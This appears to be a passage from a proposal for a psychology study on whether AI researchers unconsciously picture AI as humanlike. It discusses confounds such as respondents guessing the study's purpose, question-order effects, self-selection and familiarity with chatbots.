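Respondents may guess the study's purpose. Westh suspected that Barrett and Keil's students were trying to work out the point of the whole task as well as of each story. AI researchers would be better at this than students, and some already know the God experiments, because Yudkowsky cites them. The experimenters should tell invitees only that the study concerns AI, as Dreksler and colleagues did. At the end, they should ask respondents what they thought the study was about and whether they had heard of Barrett and Keil. They could then check whether excluding those who guessed changes the results. Anyone who guesses and answers "no" to everything to be safe would be easy to spot, because three of the nine statements about the sample story are true.

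Respondents who answer the questionnaire last might also adjust their professed views to match the stories they have just heard, which would hide a gap. This has probably happened if they attribute more human traits to Tolva than those who answered the questionnaire first. The group that answered first would then be safer to rely on, although the questionnaire may have made them wary.

Even with a low response rate, comparisons between versions would be fair among the people who take part, because versions are assigned at random. But the average gap among respondents could differ from the average in the field. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend an hour on the study, and they may have unusually firm views about how alien AI will be.

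An experiment can't randomly assign people to become AI researchers, so a difference between researchers and laypeople might come from education in general. Humanities professors did nearly as well as science professors at resisting mistaken intuitions about science. A comparison group of academics from other fields would help show whether knowledge of AI makes any difference.

Respondents may also draw on what they know about chatbots. Freire and colleagues note that today's systems can behave in ways that support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals, memory and social responsiveness. A researcher who falsely remembers Tolva thanking Ruth may be thinking of a chatbot, since chatbots often thank their users. The researcher would then be making a poor inference about an AI that never learned from human writing, but would not be imagining a person. The memory test for some stories could therefore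 include a statement that suits a chatbot better than an engineer, such as "Tolva offered to summarize the file for Ruth." If researchers falsely remember that statement as often as the thanks, they are probably picturing a chatbot.
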